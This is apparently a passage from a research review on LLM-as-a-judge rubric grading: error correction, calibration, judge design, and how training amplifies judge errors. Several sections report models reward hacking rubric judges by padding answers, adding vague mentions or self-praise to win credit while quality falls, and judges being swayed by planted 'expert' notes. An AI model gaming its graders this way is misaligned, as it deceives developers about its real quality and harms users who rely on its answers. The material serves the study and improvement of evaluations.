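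Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that two judges reversed the ranking of two models on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, an exam with a known answer key. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but in May 2026 the judges Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower, respectively. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma 3 (J of 0.09 and 0.18) than for Qwen 2.5 (0.38 and 0.53). They judged whole answers, but the arithmetic is the same for rubric criteria.

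The average size of a grader's errors doesn't show whether they will mislead a comparison. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, compared rules for setting how confident a model should be in each answer. They graded the answers with a program that accepts only the reference wording. It rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones, so all its errors favoured rules that give correct but differently worded answers low confidence. The rules chosen with the program's labels seemed better than the models' original confidence by 0.239 on the Brier score, the mean squared gap between confidence and correctness. Under human labels, they were worse by 0.103. On new questions they were worse by only 0.017, which could be chance.

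Feng and colleagues also examined a case in which using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge led to the wrong choice of rule. They shuffled its errors among similar answers, which changed where the errors fell but not how large they were. The wrong choice recurred in only 8.2% of the shuffles.

Published rankings can hide such problems. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), judges compared answers from Arena-Hard Auto on five criteria and then gave an overall verdict. The five criteria explained 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's overall verdicts, but only 29% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning and about 10% to 13% without it. After the verdicts were converted to Elo ratings, the criteria explained nearly 100% of the variation, and the ranking looked very stable. Having a program add up separate verdicts avoids unexplained overall verdicts, but the ranking can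 still look more certain than the verdicts justify.

### Correcting the pass rate

If the judge's error rates are known, the formula for the observed rate can be solved for the true one:

p = (q + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. An observed rate of 69% gives (0.69 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ 0.65 = 0.60, the true rate in the first example.

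In practice the developer has to estimate Se and Sp by comparing the judge with human labels on a calibration set. The estimates add uncertainty of their own. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate, where n is the number of criteria in the benchmark and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of met and unmet criteria in the calibration set:

variance = [q(1 − q)/n + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

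With 1,000 benchmark criteria and 100 calibration labels of each kind, the corrected 60% has a margin of error of about 8 points. The uncorrected 69% has a margin of about 3 points, but around the wrong value. Grading an unlimited number of answers would still leave the corrected rate with a margin of nearly 7 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 370 calibration labels, split evenly between the two kinds, even with unlimited benchmark data. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough, but the corrected rate in that example is zero, and they cut off the part of the interval below zero.

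In the example, the calibration labels for unmet criteria contribute about twice as much variance as those for met criteria, so a developer should collect more labels for unmet criteria. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling about ten cases of each kind first and using the results to divide the remaining budget.

These margins assume that the verdicts are independent, which is doubtful when many of them concern the same answer. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) deals with this when correcting for the errors of a judge that decides whether different reviewers' comments on a scientific paper are similar. To calculate the margin, it resamples whole papers instead of individual pairs of comments, and it also resamples the judge's estimated error rates. For a rubric benchmark, the equivalent would be to resample whole prompts.

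### When the correction fails

The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies errors in the estimates. When J is 0.09, a one-point error in the observed rate becomes an error of about 11 points in the corrected rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) requires J to be nonzero. When J is zero, the judge returns "met" equally often for met and unmet criteria, so its pass rate gives no information about the true rate.

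The corrected rate can also fall below 0% or above 100%. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, the judge correctly classified 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so it would label about 3.2% of pairs similar even if none were. If the observed rate is below this rate, the formula gives a negative number, which the paper replaces with zero.

In one extreme case, the coffee-ordering agent's release check passed all 100 conversations in a batch where people had confirmed 23 defects. When the observed pass rate is 100%, the formula becomes Sp ÷ (Se + Sp − 1), which is at least 100% whenever J is positive. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such a result gives no information about the true rate without human labels.

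They also estimate how many conversations are defective from the share that a check fails. If a check fails 10% of all conversations, catches a fifth of the defective ones and never fails a sound one, half of all conversations are defective. If it instead fails 5% of sound conversations, the estimate drops to a third. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how often the check fails sound conversations, which Zhang and colleagues had not measured.

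The correction can also fail when a developer measures one pair of error rates and applies it to every model. In the example with models A and B, the judge wrongly passes 20.5 of the 55 failures, so its pooled Sp is about 0.63. Correcting with this value gives model A 81% and model B 64%, which widens A's false lead from 10.5 to nearly 17 points. Using each model's own Sp (0.40 for A and 0.90 for B) recovers the true rates of 70% and 75%.

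Fiedler's results show the same problem with real models. The table gives Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5 in percentage points in May 2026.

| Subject and judge | True lead | Uncorrected | One correction for both | Separate corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 |
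| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 |

A shared correction made the estimate worse in all four cases. Separate corrections were closer to the truth, but those for biology were too uncertain to be useful. With Mistral Large, the interval ran from −64 to +53 points.

Fiedler suggests comparing J for the two models before applying the same correction to both. This would have given a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the difference in J could have been due to chance. A shared correction is especially risky when two models are nearly equal, because even a small bias can make the wrong one score higher.

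Fiedler also tested PPI++, a method that starts from the pass rate in a human-labelled sample of each model's answers and uses the judge's verdicts to refine it. The method gives those verdicts less weight when the judge is worse. In mathematics, PPI++ came within about a point of the true lead. In biology, it correctly identified the leading model but estimated a lead of about 14 points, roughly three times the true one.

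Another solution is to use a taxonomy to measure Se and Sp separately for each type of criterion, but getting enough labels is difficult. In a simulation, Ameur and colleagues divided agents' trajectories into 48 types. With 600 labels, only 21% of the trajectories belonged to types with at least five examples of each outcome. With 4,800 labels, 80% did, but the average error in an agent's estimated success rate was still 7.7 points.

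Ameur and colleagues recommend random human audits. A model first predicts the correct label for each case from the judge's verdict and features of the trajectory. People then label a random sample, and each difference between a human label and the prediction is weighted by one divided by the case's chance of selection. If people check 12% of cases, each difference counts about 8.3 times, to represent the cases that nobody checked. The estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, because it relies on random selection, which the developer controls.

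In the 48-type simulation, a 12% audit kept the average error at about 2 points. In another simulation, with four agents, a single shared correction was off by up to 24.5 points and never ranked all four correctly in 250 attempts. With random audits, the average bias for each agent stayed below 0.3 points. The audits require new human labels for every agent, which reduces the savings from automated judging.

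### How training amplifies judge errors

Unlike a benchmark, which uses a judge's verdicts once, training uses them repeatedly to change the model. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models with group relative policy optimisation, which scores several answers to the same prompt and makes the model more likely to produce those that score above the group's average.

If a judge wrongly passes a criterion for every answer in the group, all the scores rise equally. The model learns nothing from that criterion, but it doesn't learn to exploit the error either. The error does more harm when the judge passes only some of the failing answers. Suppose no answer explains that vitamin C helps the body absorb iron, but one mentions vitamin C in passing and the judge accepts it. That answer scores higher than the others, and training makes such vague mentions more common.

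Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task better. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied it by adding known faults to a judge. They trained Qwen3-4B with an ordinary judge, Qwen3.5-27B, and added 0.5 to the score whenever an answer contained a particular feature, such as self-praise.

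A reward biased by a self-praise bonus made the model score lower on two tests than it had before training. On an instruction-following test, the model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without the bonus, and 23.7 after training with it. On HealthBench, the corresponding scores were 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1.

The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, after between 68 and 478 training steps. It tended to learn this sooner when, early in training, the rewarded feature appeared more often in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. It learned to exploit a bonus for certain words after 116 steps on the instruction-following task but after 460 on the medical one. Wang and colleagues suspect that in the other two runs the model rarely produced the rewarded feature, so training had little to reinforce. The harm from a judge's error may therefore range from none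 to a lot, depending on the training run.

### Training with a weak and a strong judge

In work published in May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues studied judges with naturally occurring errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. In each field, GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, graded the answers in one run, and gpt-oss-120b graded them in another. The researchers used the three-model reference panel only to check the results.

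Every 25 training steps, they calculated what they call the exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly rewarded criteria that all three panel models reject) ÷ (weight of all newly rewarded criteria)

A criterion is newly rewarded if the training judge now returns "met" but returned "not met" 25 steps earlier. If three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2 are newly rewarded and the whole panel rejects the one with weight 3, the rate is 3/10, or 30%.

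| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with GPT-4o-mini, most of the newly rewarded criteria were ones the whole panel considered unmet. In medicine, the increase was about the same for models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. The rates for gpt-oss-120b may be somewhat too high, since it matched human experts about as well as the panel did.

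The exploitation rate, which is the share of gained credit that is false, can rise because genuine gains shrink, even if the model exploits the judge no more than before. If a model gains 100 points of genuine credit and 64 points of false credit in one period, the rate is 39%. If it gains only 34 points of genuine credit and another 64 points of false credit in a later period, the rate is 65%.

The scores provide stronger evidence. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward kept rising while the reward based on the panel's verdicts levelled off. The medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the HealthBench score was still rising at the end of training. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each combination only once, so chance could explain some of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain all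 of it because the same pattern appeared in two fields and three model sizes.

The training reward from a weak judge doesn't show when to stop training, because it continues to rise after the answers have stopped improving. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that doesn't need a panel. They have the model answer with the rubric in its prompt, then compare the probabilities the model assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the model learns to answer as if the rubric were in its prompt. In all four runs, this signal correlated closely with the panel-based reward (0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. But the signal depends on the same rubric, so it can't detect problems with the rubric.

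### Why a strong judge was not enough

Even with gpt-oss-120b as the judge, training made the answers worse in ways that the rubric didn't cover. When the panel models compared medical answers from before and after training, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts if they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% if they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

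Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what the rubrics reward. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, those that require an answer to contain something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight. Those that require the judge to verify a fact or check that something is absent carried 8.6%. During training, the share of content requirements that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of verification and absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers also became longer and contained more false claims. A longer answer has more chances to include what the rubric requires, and the rubric deducts little for errors or padding.

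This evidence is correlational, and the comparison without a rubric relies on the judges' own standards of quality. A general bias toward short answers probably isn't the cause, since language-model judges tend to rate long ones higher. With the better judge, gpt-oss-120b, overall quality fell less than half as much as with GPT-4o-mini in medicine, and less than a fifth as much in science.

HealthBench's criteria are similarly imbalanced, with 76.1% of the weight on things an answer should contain. The rise in the HealthBench score under the strong judge is therefore limited evidence that the medical answers improved.

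### When easy criteria outweigh a critical one

The way a program adds up the points can cause a similar problem, even when every verdict is correct. Suppose a parent asks about a baby's fever, and the rubric gives 4 points for advising urgent care and 1 point for each of six general tips. An answer with all six tips but no mention of urgent care earns 6 out of 10, which is more than the 4 points earned by a safer answer that gives only the urgent advice.

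*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) tests whether models learn to exploit judge errors. In one experiment, a model edited answers to 300 medical cases, and a judge scored them before and after the edits. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, no more than the change from a harmless paraphrase.

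The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B with different ways of combining the criteria. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each case. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
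| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the maximum length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with conditions that void them | 35.0 | 36.8 |

After training on the weighted sum, coverage rose but appropriateness fell by more than half. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Limiting the length barely helped, but grouping the same criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the drop.

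Grouping criteria changes how much each improvement raises the reward. Suppose a model meets an easy criterion in 90% of its answers and a hard one in 20%, and both have the same weight. Under a weighted sum, one more percentage point on either criterion raises the average reward by the same amount. If an answer must meet both criteria to be rewarded, and the criteria are independent, an extra point on the hard one raises the average reward 4.5 times as much as an extra point on the easy one (0.90 ÷ 0.20).

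Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the problem to what the rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to the weighted sum. The table supports both explanations, because grouping the same criteria made a clear difference but left appropriateness far below the untrained model's. The last version, which did slightly better, adds conditions missing from the original criteria, such as giving no credit for a group if the answer delays urgent care.

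The problem also depends on the subject. With a weighted sum, appropriateness fell in medicine, science and dialogue but rose by 16 points in writing. Comparisons without a rubric were least reliable in science, where GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model in 90.3% of pairs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 1.2%.

Grouping also has drawbacks. When all the criteria formed one group, every answer received the same reward in about two-thirds of the sets of answers to the same prompt, and the model learned nothing from those sets. The judge in these experiments also returned one verdict for each group, which turns separate criteria into a compound criterion, and judges often pass compound criteria when a part is missing. The all-or-nothing rule from the clinic's appointment message would keep the verdicts separate but produce more wrong fails.

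## Changing the judge to reduce particular errors

Wrong verdicts distort scores and rewards even when the rubric is sound, so developers also try to improve the judge. They can change the number of criteria it grades at once, the instructions in its prompt, the number of verdicts they combine, its training data and the evidence it can inspect. Each change works better for some errors than others. For example, running a judge three times and taking the majority verdict can remove an occasional error, but not a consistent tendency to accept half-met requirements.

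### One criterion per call, with reasons first

Pan and colleagues tested two changes together in March 2026. The judge received either all the criteria for an answer in one call or one criterion per call, and it either returned only verdicts or wrote out its reasons first. The table gives balanced accuracy, in percent, on a sample of RubricEval.

| How the judge worked | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
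| All criteria in one call, verdicts only | 63.4 | 61.0 |
| All criteria in one call, reasons first | 70.4 | 69.9 |
| One criterion per call, verdict only | 75.5 | 69.0 |
| One criterion per call, reasons first | 82.2 | 77.4 |

Separate calls added about 12 points for GPT-4.1 and 8 for Qwen2.5-32B, and written reasons added roughly 7 to 9 points for each model. A developer who makes both changes gets nearly the sum of the two gains.

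Pan and colleagues suggest that a judge given many criteria may neglect some of them, and that writing reasons ties the verdict to evidence. They report the gains by kind of instruction but not by criterion type. With reasons, separate calls raised GPT-4.1 from 57.9% to 83.5% on multi-turn conversations, but only from 79.7% to 81.5% on conversations with a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer). Conversation length does not seem to explain the difference. Most RubricEval cases of both kinds come from *AdvancedIF*, a benchmark by He, Li and colleagues (2025), in which conversations with a system prompt average about 11 turns and multi-turn conversations average fewer than 8.

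RubricEval probably exaggerates how much GPT-4.1 benefits from separate calls because of how the benchmark was built. It leaves out the criteria on which GPT-4.1 and three other judges agreed when they checked everything in one call, and the labels in its easy subset are verdicts that the same four judges reached in separate calls with explanations. GPT-4.1 scored 95.7% on that subset using separate calls with explanations, but this score partly measures whether it agrees with its own earlier verdicts. Qwen2.5-32B did not help label the data, so its 8-point gain from separate calls is a better guide to the benefit.

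Making a separate call for each criterion can be very expensive when the material is long. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, tried a judge that rereads an agent's complete trajectory for every criterion. The trajectories came from investment-banking tasks with 67 to 128 criteria each. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, each request used about 357,000 tokens and one task cost $189, so the researchers stopped the run.

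### Several criteria per call

Putting a few criteria into each call saves money and, on some material, reduces accuracy only slightly. Peng and colleagues tested this in June 2026 with six judges on a fifth of RuVerBench. On research reports, calls with two to four criteria changed the judges' scores by between −6.5 and +2.3 points compared with separate calls. On coding trajectories, the losses were much larger. Kimi K2.6's score fell by 20.0 points with two criteria per call, and GLM-5.1's fell by 4.9 points with two and 35.4 with five. Every judge's score fell when calls contained four or five criteria.

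Peng and colleagues attribute the losses to the evidence being scattered across tool calls, edits and repairs. A judge with five criteria has to search the same long record five times. Some of the loss could instead come from formatting errors. A grouped call has to return a list with the right identifier beside each verdict, and Peng and colleagues replaced any reply they could not parse with random verdicts. They do not report how often they did this, but if it was often, a better output format would recover part of the loss.

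In November 2026, Dücker and colleagues found almost no loss in performance from much larger groups. Their judge, Gandalf, is itself an agent that opens files and runs checks before returning verdicts. They tested it on 2,464 criteria labeled by investment bankers and measured F1 on unmet criteria, which combines the share of "not met" verdicts that are right with the share of unmet criteria that the judge detects.

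| Criteria per session | F1 (Gemini 3 Flash) | Cost of grading all 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.858 | $9.87 |
| 32 | 0.873 | $15.52 |
| 16 | 0.880 | $25.72 |
| 8 | 0.874 | $43.10 |
| 4 | 0.870 | $71.85 |

Gandalf can return to the files for each criterion, whereas the judges in RuVerBench had to answer everything in a single reply. That may be why grouping criteria hurt them and not Gandalf, but the two tests also used different tasks and models. A developer can find out whether grouping hurts a particular judge by having it grade the same criteria together and separately.

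### Strict and flexible prompts

To test whether stricter instructions correct a judge that is too lenient, Peng and colleagues added a few sentences to their usual prompt. The strict version tells the judge to mark a criterion "met" only when the answer satisfies it explicitly and completely, and "not met" when the evidence is implied, ambiguous or partial. The flexible version tells the judge to accept different wording with the same meaning. The table gives the change in each judge's score, in points, in June 2026.

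| Judge | Coding, strict | Coding, flexible | Reports, strict | Reports, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −9.2 | −2.5 | −4.0 | +1.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.0 | −8.1 | −2.5 | −1.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | −4.6 | −4.1 | −2.9 | +2.4 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +2.8 | +1.8 | +1.0 | −0.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +8.5 | −5.6 | −2.6 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +11.8 | −5.2 | +0.4 | −0.7 |

In the coding results, a strict prompt seems to help only lenient judges. Suppose a lenient judge is right on 95% of met criteria and 50% of unmet ones, and a strict prompt changes these figures to 90% and 75%. Its balanced accuracy rises from 72.5% to 82.5%. If the same prompt moves a well-balanced judge from 85% on both to 75% and 90%, its balanced accuracy falls from 85% to 82.5%. On coding trajectories, Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-oss-120b did better with the strict prompt and worse with the flexible one, as lenient judges would.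 Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 did worse with both, as judges already close to the right standard would.

Peng and colleagues do not report wrong passes and wrong fails for each prompt, so readers cannot check whether the two judges that gained were lenient. Their explanation is that weaker judges are more sensitive to wording. Seed 2.0 Pro gained from both prompts on coding, which neither leniency nor strictness would explain.

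The coding figures also rest on very few unmet criteria. The subset has about 169 coding criteria, of which roughly 29 would be unmet if the mix matches the full test set. The score averages balanced accuracy across four categories, and the planning category would have only about three unmet criteria. Changing the verdict on one of those three would move the overall score by about 4 points, so a few verdicts could account for much of Qwen3.5-27B's gain.

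Dücker and colleagues measured both kinds of error when they gave Gandalf written guidance on banking conventions and on how to inspect the files. With the guidance, Gandalf returned "not met" 2.2 percentage points more often, which reduced wrong passes but added wrong fails. It caught 2.4 points more of the unmet criteria, but the share of its "not met" verdicts that were right fell by 3.0 points. F1 did not clearly change.

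A narrow instruction can address one error without making the judge stricter or more lenient overall. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends marking some criteria as conditional and leaving them out of the score if the condition never arises. For example, if a criterion requires an agent to report failed tests and every test passes, the judge has no reason to penalise the agent for reporting none. The paper also recommends writing the rubric and grading the answer in separate calls, because a model that does both at once tailors the criteria to what the agent did. It presents both recommendations as lessons from working with agents' logs.

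### Repeated votes by one judge

Taking the majority of several runs helps on criteria where the judge is usually right and does harm where it is usually wrong. If the judge has a probability p of returning the right verdict on a criterion, and the runs are independent, a majority of three is right with this probability:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

| Right on a single run | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
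|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 90% |
| 40% | 35% | 27% |

In June 2026, Peng and colleagues reported the effect of taking a majority vote over a judge's repeated runs. On coding trajectories, DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 3.3 points from three votes, 4.3 from five and 4.0 from nine. Gains on research reports never exceeded 1.2 points. On coding, gpt-oss-120b gained 0.6 points from three votes but scored 3.6 points lower with nine votes than with one. It was wrong in most of its nine runs on about a fifth of the criteria. A single run still got 10.5% of those criteria right by luck, but a majority of three got only 6.5% right and a majority of seven 2.4%.

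A developer can cheaply check whether voting is worth paying for by running the judge a few times on the same answers. *Rubricon* (2026), a paper on a method for generating rubrics, reports that in October 2026 GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria over eight runs. With a judge that stable, taking five votes would cost five times as much and change very few verdicts, so it would correct few errors.

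### Several different judges

A panel of different models can correct a judge's consistent errors if the other members do not make the same ones. Two studies of how often judges share errors seem to conflict, but they define overlap differently. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of three leading judges overlapped by only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding trajectories. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found in September 2026 that judges repeated 96.0% of another judge's most confident errors.

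Peng and colleagues do not give their formula for overlap. The usual one divides the number of cases both judges got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. Suppose two judges each make 80 mistakes on the same 1,000 criteria. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will share about 6.4 by chance (8% of 80), and at least one judge will be wrong on about 154 criteria, so the overlap will be about 4%. An overlap of 16.1% would require about 22 shared mistakes, more than three times as many. If the formula instead divides by one judge's mistakes, the overlap expected by chance is 8%, and 16.1% is still twice that. The three judges' errors are therefore related, though most are not shared.

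With an overlap this low, a panel could still help. If each of three judges makes 80 mistakes and every pair shares 22, a majority vote is wrong on between 22 and about 67 of the 1,000 criteria, depending on how many of the shared mistakes all three judges make. Peng and colleagues tested only repeated votes by a single judge, so their results do not show where in that range a real panel would fall. Mahmoud and colleagues' three-model panel was no better than its best member when it required a unanimous vote to return "not met".

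*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* measured how often language-model judges repeat the errors of Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The study took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets, most of whose criteria have several grades instead of yes or no. Three language-model judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%). The share expected by chance was 50.3%, estimated from how often each judge gives that answer on other cases with the same criterion and the same label.

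Confident errors are an extreme sample. Across all of Jev's errors, the share repeated was 18.8 to 34.2 percentage points above chance on six datasets and 8.6 points above it on the seventh. HealthBench, which has yes-or-no criteria, is the closest match to ordinary rubric grading. On that dataset, the three judges repeated 44.4% of the confident errors of a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, compared with an expected 24.8%. Some of the repeated errors may also be reasonable verdicts, since 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors on the datasets with several human raters were on cases where the raters had disagreed.

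The findings are therefore compatible. Good judges make many mistakes that other judges don't make, and a panel can outvote these. But when a judge is confidently wrong, other judges are likely to make the same mistake, so agreement across a panel is weak protection against confident mistakes.

The same study also tested two ways of combining judges. Taking the median verdict of several judges never clearly beat the most accurate of them. In a cascade, Jev graded everything and sent the criteria it was least sure about to a language-model judge. This raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the confidence cut-off on the same data they used to measure the gain. But on seven of the nine datasets, a cascade matched the best language-model judge at less than half its cost. The main benefit of combining judges was therefore saving money,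 and this remained true when the language-model judges ran at high reasoning effort or graded whole rubrics.

### Errors that survive a new grading method

Developers also try to improve a judge by changing the procedure around the model. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* tested several procedures in 2026 on 931 runs in which agents operated Android phones and which humans had labeled as successes or failures. One procedure gives the judge only the last screen, another every screenshot, and a third a text log. The study looked for errors that at least four of five existing procedures made with the same underlying model.

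| Underlying model | Wrong passes | Wrong fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 18 | 30 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 71 | 7 | 78 |
| Common to both | 17 | 5 | 22 |

If the two sets of errors were unrelated, they would have about 4 runs in common instead of 22. Most of the overlap is in wrong passes. Qwen2.5-VL-72B shared 17 of GPT-5-mini's 18 persistent wrong passes, but only 5 of GPT-5-mini's 30 persistent wrong fails. Switching from GPT-5-mini to Qwen2.5-VL-72B would probably remove many of the wrong fails, keep nearly all the wrong passes and add about 54 new wrong passes. The paper suggests that the 22 shared cases are ambiguous. They could also just be hard for both models, and a few of the labels may be wrong, since pairs of annotators agreed on only 88.4% of runs before they discussed their differences.

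Elaborate methods brought little benefit. A simple judge that reads 48 screenshots spread evenly over the run was 90.8% accurate with GPT-5-mini and 90.9% with Gemini 3 Flash. It was the best method or within 1.2 points of the best on all five underlying models. Excluding two purpose-built methods that did badly, the choice of model explained 49% of the variation in accuracy and the choice of method explained 11%.

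The two models erred for different reasons, so they would need different remedies. GPT-5-mini's most common persistent error, in 12 of 48 cases, was to rely on the last screen and miss a task that the agent had completed earlier. Qwen2.5-VL-72B overlooked a stated condition, such as "nearest" in a request for a car park, in 27 of its 78 cases and accepted incomplete work in another 27. Showing the judge more of the run should help reduce reliance on the last screen. With GPT-5-mini, the simple judge was 91.2% accurate with 16 screenshots at a quarter of the original resolution and 87.1% accurate with three at full resolution, but that comparison measures overall accuracy, not the rate of this error.

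Which error a developer should reduce first depends on how the verdicts will be used. When the study used judges to rank agents, balanced accuracy predicted how reliable the ranking was (a correlation of 0.87), but precision, the share of "success" verdicts that are right, did not predict it at all. In training, wrong passes may do more harm. GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B were both 88.8% accurate on the training tasks, but GPT-5.2 had a precision of 93.7% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B 80.2%. At its best point, the agent trained with GPT-5.2 succeeded on 42.6% of the easy tasks, compared with 39.9% for the other agent. By the end of training, the two agents performed equally well on the full set of tasks, so the difference is only suggestive.

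### Training a judge on labelled verdicts

A judge can also learn from examples. He et al. (2025) trained a language model on verdicts they collected from human annotators, then used it as the judge while training Llama 4 Maverick to follow instructions. They report that the trained judge worked better than an untrained one. Llama's score on *AdvancedIF* rose by 6.7 points, but that gain came from the whole procedure, which also included a trained rubric writer and extra criteria to discourage reward hacking. The benchmark's standard judge is another language model, o3-mini, whose errors could also affect the figure.

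Human labels are expensive, and some projects replace them with a larger model's verdicts. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes small judges trained on GPT-4o's verdicts to return all the verdicts for a rubric in one reply. Such a judge is cheap to run, but it can learn GPT-4o's mistakes, such as those on criteria about order. A test that uses GPT-4o's verdicts as reference labels would count a copied mistake as correct.

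Both projects train on verdicts in general, not on one type of error. To target a particular type, a developer could train on pairs of answers that differ in a single respect. Pan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 make minimal edits that each reversed the correct verdict on an answer, and similar edits would produce such pairs. If the judge overlooks missing reasons, one answer might say "Don't drink tea with your iron tablets" and the other might add that tea reduces absorption. The training data would also need cases in which the criterion asks only for the advice and both answers pass. Otherwise the judge might become stricter and start to add requirements.

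Such an experiment could also help settle whether some errors are unavoidable. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) repeats the view of Mahmoud and colleagues that the stable mix of wrong passes reflects fundamental limits of rubric grading. If training the judge on missing reasons made that error much rarer and left the others as common as before, the mix would depend on the training rather than on a fixed limit.

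### Judges that can inspect the evidence

A judge cannot check a spreadsheet formula if it sees only the text of the cells. In November 2026, Dücker and colleagues compared their judge, Gandalf, with judges that have less access. Gandalf, running on Gemini 3 Flash, works in a copy of the agent's workspace, where it can open the original files and run code but cannot alter the agent's work. Archipelago reads text that a program has extracted from the changed files. AutoRubric reads the trajectory, including recorded tool calls and their results, but not the files. The table gives the percentage of wrong verdicts.

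| What the judge had to check | Gandalf | Archipelago | AutoRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking: dates and sequence | 7.0 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| Banking: recalculated figures | 7.0 | 9.0 | 11.8 |
| Banking: accounting conventions | 10.9 | 13.0 | 16.2 |
| Banking: visual presentation | 16.1 | 16.2 | 17.0 |
| Banking: values traced across files | 15.4 | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| All banking criteria | 9.2 | 10.3 | 11.1 |
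| All personal-assistant criteria | 5.3 | 21.8 | 7.6 |

Access to the files seems to help most with sequence, recalculation and accounting conventions. It does not help with tracing a value from one file to another, which is hard for all three judges. In the personal-assistant tasks, many criteria concern actions such as sending a message or creating a calendar event, and extracted file text is poor evidence of these actions. AutoRubric could see the recorded calls and did almost as well as Gandalf, so for these criteria a good record of what the agent did was nearly as useful as tools. AutoRubric cost $1.43 for the whole set, compared with $7.68 for Gandalf.

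These comparisons are between complete systems, so they do not isolate the effect of any one tool. F1 did not clearly change when Dücker and colleagues removed Gandalf's access to the agent's specialised tools, such as the market-data platform, but still let it open files. The agents had already saved most of the data they retrieved, and many criteria stated the expected figure.

Tools also fail to protect a judge from suggestion. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files. They ran each judge three times on an agent's work and took the majority verdict on whether the agent had succeeded. Then they repeated the runs with a note claiming that a domain expert had already reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset.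 With Claude Sonnet 4.6, even a remark from someone who admitted they had only skimmed the work overturned about one correct verdict in ten.

Brown and colleagues had three models compare each overturned verdict with the judge's earlier run and assign it one of three causes. One of these models, Claude Opus 4.7, was also one of the four judges.

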